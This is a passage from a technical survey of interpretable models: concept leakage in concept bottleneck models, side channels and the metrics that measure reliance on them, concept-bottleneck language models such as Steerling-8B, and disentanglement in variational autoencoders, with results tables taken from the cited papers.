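*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that exposes this gap between content and use. Its models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by a known rule about body parts in which pointy feet count the most. Feet come in ten shapes. Six appear in the training pictures, and the models receive one concept for each of those six. In the test, 40% of the robots have feet in one of the other four shapes. All six foot concepts are then false, so the correct concept values no longer indicate whether the feet are pointy. The researchers therefore know exactly what information the concept set lacks.

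The researchers compared four designs. The ordinary CBM gives each concept one number. A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a list of numbers, and ProbCBM gives it a list with some randomness. An energy-based CBM (ECBM) scores how well an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together. The table shows their leakage scores from one training run each. Its last column comes from a separate test over ten runs, in which the researchers "corrected" concepts by entering the model's own prediction for each, rounded to yes or no. This doesn't change any concept's yes-or-no value, so any change in accuracy comes from replacing what the model had stored along with that value.

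| Model | CTL | ICL | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The ECBM's concepts have by far the least leakage according to the leakage scores, but the model ordinarily relies very little on them to predict the answer. It encodes the image once and uses that encoding both to detect the concepts and to predict the answer directly. Another part predicts the answer from the concepts. In the settings that Skirzyński and colleagues used, the direct path ordinarily has a weight of 1 and the path from the concepts has a weight of 0.01. The direct path's weight drops to zero only when a user corrects a concept, and the model then answers from its concepts. This switch explains why accuracy fell by 6 points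 in the test even though every concept kept its value.

The low score correctly describes the units, which carry almost no extra information about the answer. Training does little to push such information into them when the image can reach the answer by another path. Koh and colleagues' bird model with concepts as a side task could also score low for this reason. A CTL near zero therefore supports the claim that a model reasons through its concepts only if separate evidence shows that the answer depends on them.

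The concept loss affected the ECBM's decisions without making them pass through the concepts. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the concept terms, its accuracy before any correction rose by about 8 points. Learning an incomplete set of concepts had apparently made the shared encoding less informative about the answer.

The ordinary CBM shows the opposite mismatch. Its CTL is about thirty times the ECBM's, yet rounding its answers did not hurt its performance, so its predictor was not relying on fine differences between values on the robots tested. Any extra information it used must have been in the yes-or-no answers themselves. For instance, a detector for square pointy feet could output "yes" for an unfamiliar pointy foot.

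A representation can also contain information in a form the predictor can't use. A simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could use the CEM's values for the foot concepts to identify whether the feet were pointy, with about 99% accuracy or better. The same kind of classifier trained on familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the run. The CEM's own predictor, also trained only on familiar feet, made little use of this information.

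### Changing the concepts and watching the answer

Content scores can mislead in either direction, so researchers also change the concepts and see whether the model's answer changes. The shuffling test does this by mixing up the concept labels during training. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports results from this test using 892 concepts on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Random guessing would give 1% accuracy.

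Hard CBMs and latent class CBMs, the design the paper introduces, both fell to 1.0% accuracy. A stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts, kept 5.0%. Label-free CBMs need no human labels because a language model writes the list of concepts and CLIP, a network that rates how well a caption fits an image, supplies their values. These models scored 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when the concepts were properly matched, so their accuracy did not depend on what the concepts meant.

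Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof about random mixtures suggests why, because a layer trained on shuffled labels amounts to a set of arbitrary mixtures of the network's internal values. Mahinpei and colleagues' random dividing lines worked the same way on a smaller scale.

The shuffling test has two limits. Label-free CBMs normally discard concepts that the network fails to learn, and this filter would have removed every shuffled concept, so the researchers had to switch it off. The result therefore shows what the layer can do without meaningful concepts, which is not quite the same as what it does with them. Hard CBMs can pass the test trivially, because the encoder that best fits shuffled labels outputs each concept's overall frequency for every image, and rounding turns those frequencies into a single pattern shared by all images. A score at chance therefore doesn't rule out that a hard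 CBM's mistakes carry information when the labels are real.

The paper's other test uses models trained on the real labels. It measures each model's accuracy first with its own concept predictions, then after a user has revealed the true value of every concept. If the predictor uses what the concepts mean, the true values should raise accuracy. They did for the hard, stochastic and latent class models, but they sharply lowered the accuracy of the label-free ones. The effect appeared well before all the concepts had been revealed. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten kinds of object, revealing 50 of 143 concepts raised a hard CBM's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% and lowered a label-free CBM's from 86.7% to 77.8%.

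Accuracy could also fall like this without leakage, because the concept CLIP measures may differ from the one in the test labels. Skirzyński and colleagues' test with rounded answers can distinguish the two explanations, since it enters the model's own answers after rounding them. They ran it on label-free CBMs with three automatically produced sets of robot concepts. Entering the true values lowered accuracy by 14.7, 7.8 and 5.2 points, while entering the models' own rounded answers lowered it by 11.3, 7.8 and 5.2 points. Almost all of the loss came from discarding the exact values, as we would expect from leakage.

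They also compared label-free CBMs with ordinary ones on real photographs:

| Images | Source of the concepts | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | Label-free | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species | Human annotators | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species | Label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |

On the bird data, the label-free model is 45 points more accurate than the model with human concepts, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would pick it, even though corrections from a well-informed user make it worse. The bird figures come from a single training run on the raw attribute labels, and the lack of Koh and colleagues' cleaning puts the model with human concepts at a disadvantage. The skin-lesion results, averaged over several runs, show the same contrast, but it is less pronounced. The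 label-free model's accuracy fell as low as 60.0% after corrections to at most two concepts, then recovered most of the loss.

With more flexible designs, the choice of concepts can also have almost no effect on accuracy. On the robots, the CEM's accuracy before corrections stayed between 83.8% and 85.8% across five concept sets, which ranged from the features in the true rule to single words that CLIP had ranked. The CBMs' accuracy varied from 71.9% to 84.5%. Parisini and colleagues argue that CEMs leak whatever their settings, because training checks only the probability attached to each concept, so the list of numbers that the predictor reads can hold anything.

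### What it costs to stop the leaks

Hard concepts are the simplest remedy. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much accuracy they lose on the bird photographs and proposed a way to reduce the loss. A hard CBM usually predicts each concept separately, so it can predict unrealistic combinations, such as fur and scales together in an animal classifier. Their autoregressive version predicts the concepts one after another, and each prediction is based on the image and the concepts already chosen. Concept accuracy in the table is the share of images for which all 112 concepts are predicted correctly.

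| Model | Species accuracy | All concepts right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% |
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 82.7% | 47.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 82.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% |

The joint model with the smallest concept weight almost never predicted the full set of concepts correctly, but it identified the right species four times out of five. Species accuracy was 3.2 points lower with rounding than in the best joint model, and 1.0 point lower with the autoregressive version. On a second task, predicting a warning score from hospital patients' vital signs, the autoregressive model scored 48.5%, slightly higher than the soft models, which reached at most 48.0%.

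Leakage cannot explain all of the hard models' advantage. The soft independent model and the hard model both train their encoders on the concepts alone, yet the hard model gets all concepts right 68.0% of the time and the soft one 48.1%. Havasi and colleagues also trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data instead of 60, and gave it a two-layer label predictor where the soft models had a linear one. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* makes a cleaner comparison, because its soft and hard models share the same type of encoder. Rounding the concept predictions lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on the birds (67.5% to 67.3%, with the difference calculated from unrounded percentages), 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100.

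The autoregressive model also takes longer to train. Havasi and colleagues report approximately four and a half hours for the bird version, compared with under one hour for a soft model. Latent class CBMs model the links between concepts with less computation. They first estimate which of several typical combinations of concepts an image shows, such as "black all over", and then adjust each concept within it. When a user corrects one concept, combinations that fit the correction become more likely and the other concepts shift accordingly. The predictor still receives only yes-or-no values. On the birds, this design reached 72.4% accuracy, above both the soft and the hard model. Five corrections raised its accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary hard CBM after the same number.

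These gains could come from an encoder that recognises a kind of bird and reports its standard attributes, rather than from a model that works out the species from separate observations of wings and beaks. Two results are what one would expect from such an encoder. The autoregressive model gets all 112 attributes right in 81.4% of photographs, almost the same share as it gets the species right (81.7%). The latent class model's average uncertainty about the whole list of attributes is 1.21 nats, about as much as a choice among three or four equally likely lists.

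Skirzyński and colleagues point out that typed decision models now use the same bottleneck design. A language model answers fixed questions about an input, giving a probability for each option, and a developer's rule turns the answers into an action. If the rule uses only the chosen options, the system works like a hard CBM. Unlike a trained predictor, a handwritten rule also cannot learn to exploit small differences in the probabilities.

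Minimal CBMs take another approach and keep continuous values. Almudévar and colleagues train them to maximise

(fit to the answer) + β × (fit to the concepts) − γ × Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ)).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here p is the distribution of values a unit takes for one photograph, and q is the distribution it should take for every photograph with the same concept value. For a yes-or-no concept, q is centred at 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and the encoder adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence then equals half the squared distance between the unit's centre and its target. A "black wings" unit centred at 3.2 instead of 3 adds 0.02 nats, multiplied by γ. An intervention needs no percentile rule, because the user's correction moves the unit to the target for the right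 value.

The coin-flip example shows how this penalty differs from a heavier concept loss. Suppose the encoder moves the unit's centre up by a small distance *d* when the hidden bit is 1 and down by *d* when it is 0. The penalty is γ × *d*²/2. Through noise of standard deviation 1, the predictor can gain at most ½ ln(1 + *d*²) nats of information about the bit, which is never more than *d*²/2. So when γ is at least 1, the penalty is at least as large as the gain, however small the leak. Under the concept loss alone, a small enough leak always lowered the total loss. When γ is below 1, some leaks can lower it again.

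Removing leakage also removes any accuracy that depended on it. This loss is small when the concepts are complete, as in Havasi and colleagues' experiments. On Almudévar and colleagues' shape tasks, where the concepts carried little information about the answer, a penalty that removed all the leakage would have to reduce accuracy about as much as binary concepts did. For such incomplete sets, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel so that the missing information can bypass the concept units.

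## Models with a side channel: how much of the decision goes around the concepts

Kalampalikis and colleagues show how much a side channel can contribute when the concept set is incomplete. They used small images of ten types of clothing and accessory. Their eight concepts were broad, such as "clothes" and "tops", and a top can be a T-shirt, a pullover or a shirt. A predictor given the true concepts was right 60.0% of the time. Their own model scored 57.1% without a side channel and 92.4% with one, close to the 92.7% of an ordinary network.

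On the same images, an ordinary CBM with no side channel scored 91.2%, which it could only do by leaking. Leakage and side channels therefore both supply information the concepts lack, but a designer knows where the side channel is. Kalampalikis and colleagues prevented leakage in their own model by connecting each type of clothing only to the concepts relevant to it. Their side channel also seemed to work as intended. Its units for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify completely, hardly changed from image to image, while its units for T-shirts and shirts varied a lot.

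An ordinary training loss doesn't enforce this division of work, because the loss is just as low if the unlabelled units compute the whole answer and the label predictor doesn't use the concepts. Gao and colleagues still count such hybrid designs as intrinsically interpretable, but say they lose some of the match between explanation and computation. The amount lost depends on the trained model, so researchers have to measure it.

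### Swapping one channel at a time

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, replaced the values in one channel at a time. They entered the true concepts in the concept channel, then the concepts of another randomly chosen image, and finally random values in the side channel. They trained the label predictor on true concept values, so the concepts it learned from were perfectly reliable.

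One of their tasks used CIFAR-100, whose 100 kinds of object fall into 20 groups of five. The groups were the only concepts, so a model that uses only the group can be right at most 20% of the time. Another task used the bird photographs with the cleaned attributes, which identify the species completely.

They also tried three ways to keep concept information out of the side channel. The first penalises correlations between the two channels, and the second removes correlations by whitening. The third penalises an estimate of their mutual information, which also covers nonlinear relationships. A second network provides this estimate by learning to predict the side channel's values from the concepts. The penalty grows when that network predicts better for concepts and side-channel values from the same image than for those from different images.

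| Task and model | Accuracy as trained | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, no side channel | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| Objects, side channel | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| Objects, correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| Objects, whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| Objects, mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds, no side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
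| Birds, side channel | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds, correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Birds, whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Birds, mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

With an unrestricted side channel, giving the model another bird's attributes lowered its accuracy by only four points. Without a side channel, the same label predictor's accuracy fell to 2% in the same test. The first model was using the side channel for work that the concept units could have done. This shows how easily a network uses an unconstrained path when it has one, but it isn't quite relocation as defined earlier, because the comparison includes no model without constrained units.

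The mutual-information penalty changed this most. On the object task, the model it produced seems to use the concept to choose a group and the side channel to choose among the group's five members. If so, its accuracy should drop to about 4% when the group is random, because the group would be right one time in twenty and the choice within it about 83% of the time. Measured accuracy was 8%, which suggests that the side channel still carried a little information about the group. With a random side channel, accuracy fell to 11%, the same as for the model with concepts alone.

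Correcting the concepts would not have revealed most of these differences. The whitened bird model and the one with the mutual-information penalty both reached 96% when given the true concepts, but when given another bird's concepts they scored 60% and 19%, respectively. A model can benefit from a correction in doubtful cases and still get most of its answers from the side channel.

The random swaps also have a weakness, which is that they can create combinations absent from the label predictor's training data, such as a side channel that points to a blackbird and concepts that describe a gull. The test shows which channel determines the label when the two conflict, which may differ from how much each contributes when they agree.

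### Scoring reliance on the side channel

A model can bypass its concepts even when its side channel adds no new information. Suppose the concepts fully determine the answer, but a linear label predictor gives them all a weight of zero and reads the answer from one unlabelled unit. The completeness score that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, which measures how much the concepts leave out, would still be perfect because the unit holds nothing that the concepts lack. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use this case to argue for measuring how much a model uses the channel.

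The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer after its side-channel value is replaced with one that doesn't depend on the input, such as the channel's average output. A score of 1 means the side channel never changes an answer.

Debot and Marra tested several designs on photographs of faces and on adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even those with flexible label predictors on the digit task, where the concepts identify the digits and so determine the sum. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss that grows with the difference between the two predictions. With this penalty, the flexible models learned to add accurately without relying on the side channel.

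Models with linear label predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The earlier example of answering "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present shows why. The concepts contain all the necessary information, but a linear predictor can't combine them correctly without help from the side channel. For instance, one unlabelled unit could be active when only the first concept is present, and another when only the second is. Using a simple, readable predictor can therefore move computation out of the readable part of the model.

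In some designs, explanations that look transparent hide how much of the decision bypasses the concepts. In one, the side channel generates a logical rule for each input, and the label predictor applies that rule to the concepts. A user might see "yes, because all five concepts are present". But the side channel is an opaque network, and it could also have produced the rule "yes, whatever the concepts are", in which case it would have determined the answer alone.

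Debot and Marra also argue that separating the two channels is neither sufficient nor necessary for reliance on concepts. A side channel that shares no information with the concepts can still determine the label. For example, the mutual-information penalty made the object model use its concepts, but accuracy still fell from 60% to 11% when the side channel became random. Conversely, a side channel that duplicates every concept is harmless if the label predictor ignores it.

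A high SIS can also be misleading. If nine out of ten faces have the same label, a model that gives that label in both modes will score highly without using the concepts. Agreement between the modes also doesn't show that the concepts alone produced the original answer, since both channels may have supported it.

Kalampalikis and colleagues use a different measure, Concept Channel Importance (CCI). It divides the credit for a model's performance between the two channels by Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each channel's credit is the average of what it adds by itself and what it adds to the other. Writing φ for these credits,

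CCI = φ(concepts) / [φ(concepts) + φ(side channel)].

Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 1, the side channel alone by 2, and both together by 2. The concepts are credited with (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the side channel with (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and the CCI is 0.25. If each channel alone reduced the loss by 2, and both together still by 2, the CCI would be 0.5, even though the model could lose either channel without getting worse.

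Kalampalikis and colleagues raise the CCI by randomly switching off the whole side channel during training, so that the label predictor sometimes has to work without it. Switching it off more often raised the CCI and made corrections more effective. Models trained with the channel almost always on had a CCI below 0.5, the minimum the researchers require. On the clothing images, accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network even when the channel was off for nearly all of training.

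That last result shows that a model with a CCI above 0.5 can still depend on the side channel for many of its decisions. The true concepts allow 60% accuracy on those images and the full model reached 92.4%, so the model needed information from the side channel for at least 32 in every 100 images. Debot and Marra found that this kind of switching improved the SIS less than their own penalty did on the face images.

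### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether researchers should try to eliminate the extra information. If the concepts are incomplete, a model restricted to them cannot be accurate, and he expects few people to use an inaccurate model just because it is easier to interpret. He therefore proposes allowing "benign leakage", in which he includes side channels.

His definition divides the representation of each concept into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when a user intervenes, and a remainder Rᵢ. In a hybrid CBM, the unlabelled units serve as a shared remainder. With R for all the remainders together, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

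- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainder contains everything the input says about the answer beyond the concepts.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of the other concepts and C₋ᵢ for their true values. The part that a user can change tells the model as much about the answer, given the rest of the layer, as the true concept would, given the other true concepts.

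If the remainder also revealed the wing colour, the "black wings" part would add less than the true concept does, and localization would fail.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second copy of the task loss to training, computed after setting every concept to its true value. He proves that minimising this loss achieves sufficiency under idealised conditions. Once the concepts are correct, the lowest loss a flexible predictor can reach is H(Y | C, R), the uncertainty about the answer Y given the concepts C and the remainder R. This equals H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C). Training cannot change the first term, so it can lower this minimum only by putting more of the information that the concepts lack about the answer into the remainder.

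The proof doesn't extend to localization. A remainder that encoded the species directly would also minimise the loss, and the label predictor could then ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to avoid this outcome because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. When the true concepts are available in known units, using them is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

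He supports this with an ordinary network that had no concept loss. During training, he set some of its units to the true concept values when computing the extra loss, and otherwise left them unconstrained. Those units came to track their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the network's answers. This suggests that the pressure towards localization is real, but 80.8% is well below the roughly 94% that units trained directly on concept labels reached on the same task.

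The main experiment used a bird task with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained CBM, which he treats as non-leaky, with a hybrid CBM that had 500 unlabelled units and was trained with the new loss. The hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, while the non-leaky model identified 47.61%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The hybrid also gained more from corrections.

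Espinosa Zarlenga compared the linear label predictors of the hybrid and non-leaky models to see whether they used concepts in the same way. For each species, he took the five largest weights in each model and counted how many belonged to the same units. The average overlap was 4.31 out of 5, close to the 4.45 between two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. A hybrid trained without the new loss had an overlap of only 2.01 with the non-leaky model. He concludes that the well-trained hybrid uses concepts much as the non-leaky model does, and asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

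The overlap shows that the new loss made the label predictor give the concepts large weights, but not how much of each decision came from them. Concept units in this model output values between 0 and 1, so five of them with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score. Five hundred unlabelled units with weights of 0.1 would add 50 if each output 1, and more if their outputs were larger. None of their weights would appear among the top five.

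The accuracies suggest that the side channel contributes a lot. The hybrid's concept predictions were no better than the non-leaky model's, and after several corrections the hybrid was more accurate than the non-leaky model with all 22 concepts corrected. The hybrid's gain of almost 26 points must therefore come from information outside the concepts. On at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid was right and the non-leaky model was wrong.

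The successful corrections also don't show how much of the decision bypasses the concepts, since Zabounidis and colleagues' whitened bird model responded well to corrections too, yet kept 60% accuracy with another bird's concepts. Swapping concepts between images, or fixing the 500 units at their averages, would be a more direct test. On a task with 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained versions with 75% of the unlabelled units switched off at random, to keep the side channel from memorising the training images.

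He replies to such doubts that a non-leaky model with missing concepts explains no more than the hybrid does. If 22 attributes cannot separate two species, they cannot explain either model's choice between them. The hybrid offers the same partial explanation and is right far more often, so he sees no reason to prefer the other model.

This is persuasive for a user who mainly wants correct answers and a way to contribute what they know. But a reader can rule out more with the non-leaky model if its concept units really don't leak, because it then gives the same answer to any two photographs with the same concept values, even when that answer is wrong. For example, someone who must check that a hospital's model ignores a patient's race could inspect the concepts and the predictor. If the model also had a side channel of 500 unlabelled units, they would have to check those too.

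### Unlabelled units in language models

A language model that writes text chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from tens of thousands of candidates, so no short list of concepts could be complete. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, therefore give their text-generating models a side channel. They add a layer near the output of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) that contains a few concept units and a larger set of unlabelled ones. A linear layer takes both as input and scores every possible next token. For a collection of news articles, the only concepts were world, sport, business and technology.

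Sun and colleagues train the side channel against a linear classifier to keep the channel from making the concept units irrelevant. The classifier learns to identify the concept from the channel's unlabelled units, while those units learn to produce values that make the classifier rate all concepts as equally likely. They discard the classifier after training.

They then tested whether the concept units could steer the text. They set one unit to 100 and the rest to 0, had the model generate 100 tokens, and checked the topic or sentiment with a separate classifier.

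| Texts | Number of concepts | Steering success with the adversarial step | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% |

The adversarial step improved steering on every dataset but changed concept accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. The concept units therefore detected their concepts about equally well in both versions but had much less influence without the step. Sun and colleagues describe steering without it as close to random, which fits the film reviews best. The concept units still had some influence in the other two datasets, where steering without the step reached 52% for news, about twice the chance rate for four topics, and 21% for encyclopedia entries, about three times the chance rate.

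A unit that controls the text when someone sets it to 100 may still contribute little at its usual values. The result also doesn't show that the unlabelled units have lost the concept. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg had already found that this kind of training can leave some of the information in place. They trained text classifiers against an opponent that tried to recover the writer's demographic attributes, until the opponent did no better than chance. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the same internal values, still recovered the attributes well above chance.

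Later results on side channels fit this history. Penalising correlations barely affected Zabounidis and colleagues' object models, but penalising mutual information, which can capture nonlinear relationships, made the models depend on their concepts. For side channels of eight or more units on that task, estimated mutual information accounted for 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy after correction, while correlation accounted for at most 13%. On the bird task, neither measure was consistently better. Sun and colleagues' opponent is linear, so it can also miss a concept encoded nonlinearly.

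Language adds a further difficulty, because topic and wording are hard to separate. If the unlabelled units help the model choose "goalkeeper" over "shareholder", they carry information about whether the text concerns sport. Removing all the information about topic would also remove information the model needs to write. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another language model. The adversarial step raised it from 59 to 116 on film reviews, but by only 2% to 7% on the other three datasets.

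### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs has tried to cover far more of a language model's output with concepts. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Just before the output, the model rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts. The first consists of about 33,000 named concepts learned from labelled text, the second of about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered in training, and the third is the remainder.

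The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account of the design, defines a concept's contribution to a token as the concept's activation multiplied by a fixed number for that concept and token, which comes from the learned weights. If "football" has an activation of 0.8 and its number for the token "goal" is 2.5, it adds 2.0 to that token's score.

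On text held out from training, Guide Labs attributes over 84% of the contribution to the concepts and the rest to the remainder. The 84% combines named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output depends on concepts that people chose in advance. Deleting the remainder had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. Such a percentage also depends on how one counts contributions that cancel. If concepts add 10 to a score and subtract 6, and the remainder adds 1, the concepts supply 80% of the net score but 94% of the total movement.

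The 84% is hard to interpret mainly because of the discovered concepts. In the 2025 design, which had no separate remainder, Ismail and colleagues trained these concepts to reproduce whatever part of the internal state the true named concepts left out. A side channel does the same job, although people can examine and name the discovered concepts afterwards. There are also far more discovered concepts than the few thousand numbers that usually make up the internal state of a model this size, so by Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof about random mixtures, they could pass on the entire state regardless of what they mean.

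Training discourages the named and discovered parts from duplicating each other, but the 2025 design did so with a penalty on their covariance, which again detects only linear relationships. The labels for named concepts also leave some freedom, because they mark which passages contain a concept but not where in the passage it occurs. A unit can satisfy them by responding anywhere in the passage, so the position of its response can carry other information.

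Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of each prediction passing through concepts rose with model size. The report also separates two claims that the 84% figure might seem to combine. The first is that a unit's contribution correctly predicts the effect of changing the unit, which the linear output layer guarantees for changes made at that point. The second is that the unit's name fully describes what it encodes. A "sports" unit that also carries information about gender would satisfy the first claim but not the second.

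Even a perfect accounting of this kind covers only the computation from the concept layer onward. It doesn't show how the transformer, the large network that processes the text before that layer, determines which concepts to activate. Guide Labs accordingly calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model" and limits its guarantee to specified questions about the output.

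## Disentanglement studies: what statistical penalties do to a representation

Most of the models so far learned their concepts from labels. Disentanglement researchers try to get readable units without them. They assume that a few independent factors, such as an object's shape, colour and position, generate each image. They then train a network on unlabelled images in the hope that each factor ends up in its own unit. In such a disentangled representation, only one unit should change if only the object's colour changes. Without labels, a statistical penalty has to separate the factors.

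### The variational autoencoder and its penalties

An autoencoder squeezes an image through a small middle layer and then rebuilds the image from that layer. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also adds noise to the middle layer, as *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains. It works in four steps:

1. The encoder reads an image and outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for each unit.
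2. The model draws the unit's value at random, zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼε, where ε is standard normal noise.
3. The decoder rebuilds the image from these sampled values.
4. Training rewards an accurate copy and charges each unit for departing from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1.

The charge for one unit is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KLⱼ = ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1).

A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image incurs no penalty and gives the decoder no information. To carry information, the unit must shift its mean or reduce its standard deviation, and either change incurs a penalty. For example, a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats.

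The β-VAE multiplies this charge by a number β greater than 1. With x for the image and z for all the sampled values, it maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image, q(z | x) is the distribution of sampled values for one image, and p(z) is the standard normal target, in which all units are independent. A larger β therefore pushes the units towards independence, but it also makes the reconstructions worse, because it penalises the information that the units carry about the image. This information, I(x; z), is part of the average KL penalty, which equals I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), where q(z) is the distribution of sampled values over all images.

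Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, instead add a penalty on the total correlation,

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(z_d)),

which is zero only if the *d* units are independent. In principle, this covers the nonlinear relationships that a penalty on ordinary correlations misses. A further method, DIP-VAE, penalises correlations only. Its first version applies the penalty to the means and its second to the sampled values.

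### Independent units can still mix the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence cannot identify the right factors. Suppose size *s* and position *p* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define

a = (s + p)/√2 and b = (s − p)/√2.

These two numbers are also independent and standard normal, because this is a rotation and a round cloud of points looks the same from every angle. A decoder that receives *a* and *b* can undo the rotation and draw the same images. But a change in size now changes both units. The images are the same and the total correlation is zero in both cases, so we can't use either to tell which pair of units is disentangled.

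The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors with continuous distributions. The proof replaces each factor's value with the share of cases that fall below it, which gives a uniform distribution, and then converts that to a standard normal distribution. It rotates the result with a matrix that has no zero entries, so every new number depends on every factor, and then reverses the two conversions. The remapped factors have the same distribution as the originals, and there are infinitely many such rotations.

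Disentanglement without labels therefore requires an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others. VAEs have one because they add noise to each unit separately. Suppose the decoder can tolerate noise of only 0.1 in size but 0.5 in position. If each factor has its own unit, the position unit can be noisier. If both units mix the factors, both need noise of 0.1, which raises the loss by about 1.5 nats per image. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) also links this separate noise to VAEs' tendency to behave like principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation. But the preference depends on how precisely the decoder needs each factor, not on which factors people would name. If size and position need the same precision, mixing them doesn't raise the loss.

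### Random seeds mattered more than the method

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well these preferences work in practice. They used six methods to train models on seven image sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. One set, dSprites, contains simple shapes that vary in size, orientation and position. Others contain pictures of cars and toys. Every model had ten units and the same architecture. Because the true factors were known, they could score each model's disentanglement in six ways.

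On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, runs with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than runs with a good one.

Someone without labels also can't reliably recognise the lucky runs. Neither the quality of the copies nor the total correlation consistently predicted disentanglement. Reusing a setting that had scored well did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time with the same images and score, but only 59.3% with different images. A label-free penalty therefore gives a user much weaker grounds for naming a unit than a concept loss does.

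### The penalty acts on samples, but people read the means

During training, the decoder receives sampled values, and most of the penalties apply to those. Afterwards, researchers usually discard the noise and use the means as the representation. Locatello and colleagues checked whether the means were as independent as the samples. They passed 10,000 images through each model, fitted a normal distribution to the units' values, and computed its total correlation:

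TC = ½(Σⱼ ln Var(zⱼ) − ln det Cov(z)).

They did this once with the samples and once with the means. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the samples and raised that of the means. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study with an eighth set of images, gives the results by method:

| Method | Samples, as the penalty grows | Means, as the penalty grows |
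|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Total correlation falls on every set | Rises substantially |
| β-TCVAE | Falls on every set | Rises substantially |
| FactorVAE | Low on all sets but one, with no clear fall | Rises, but less |
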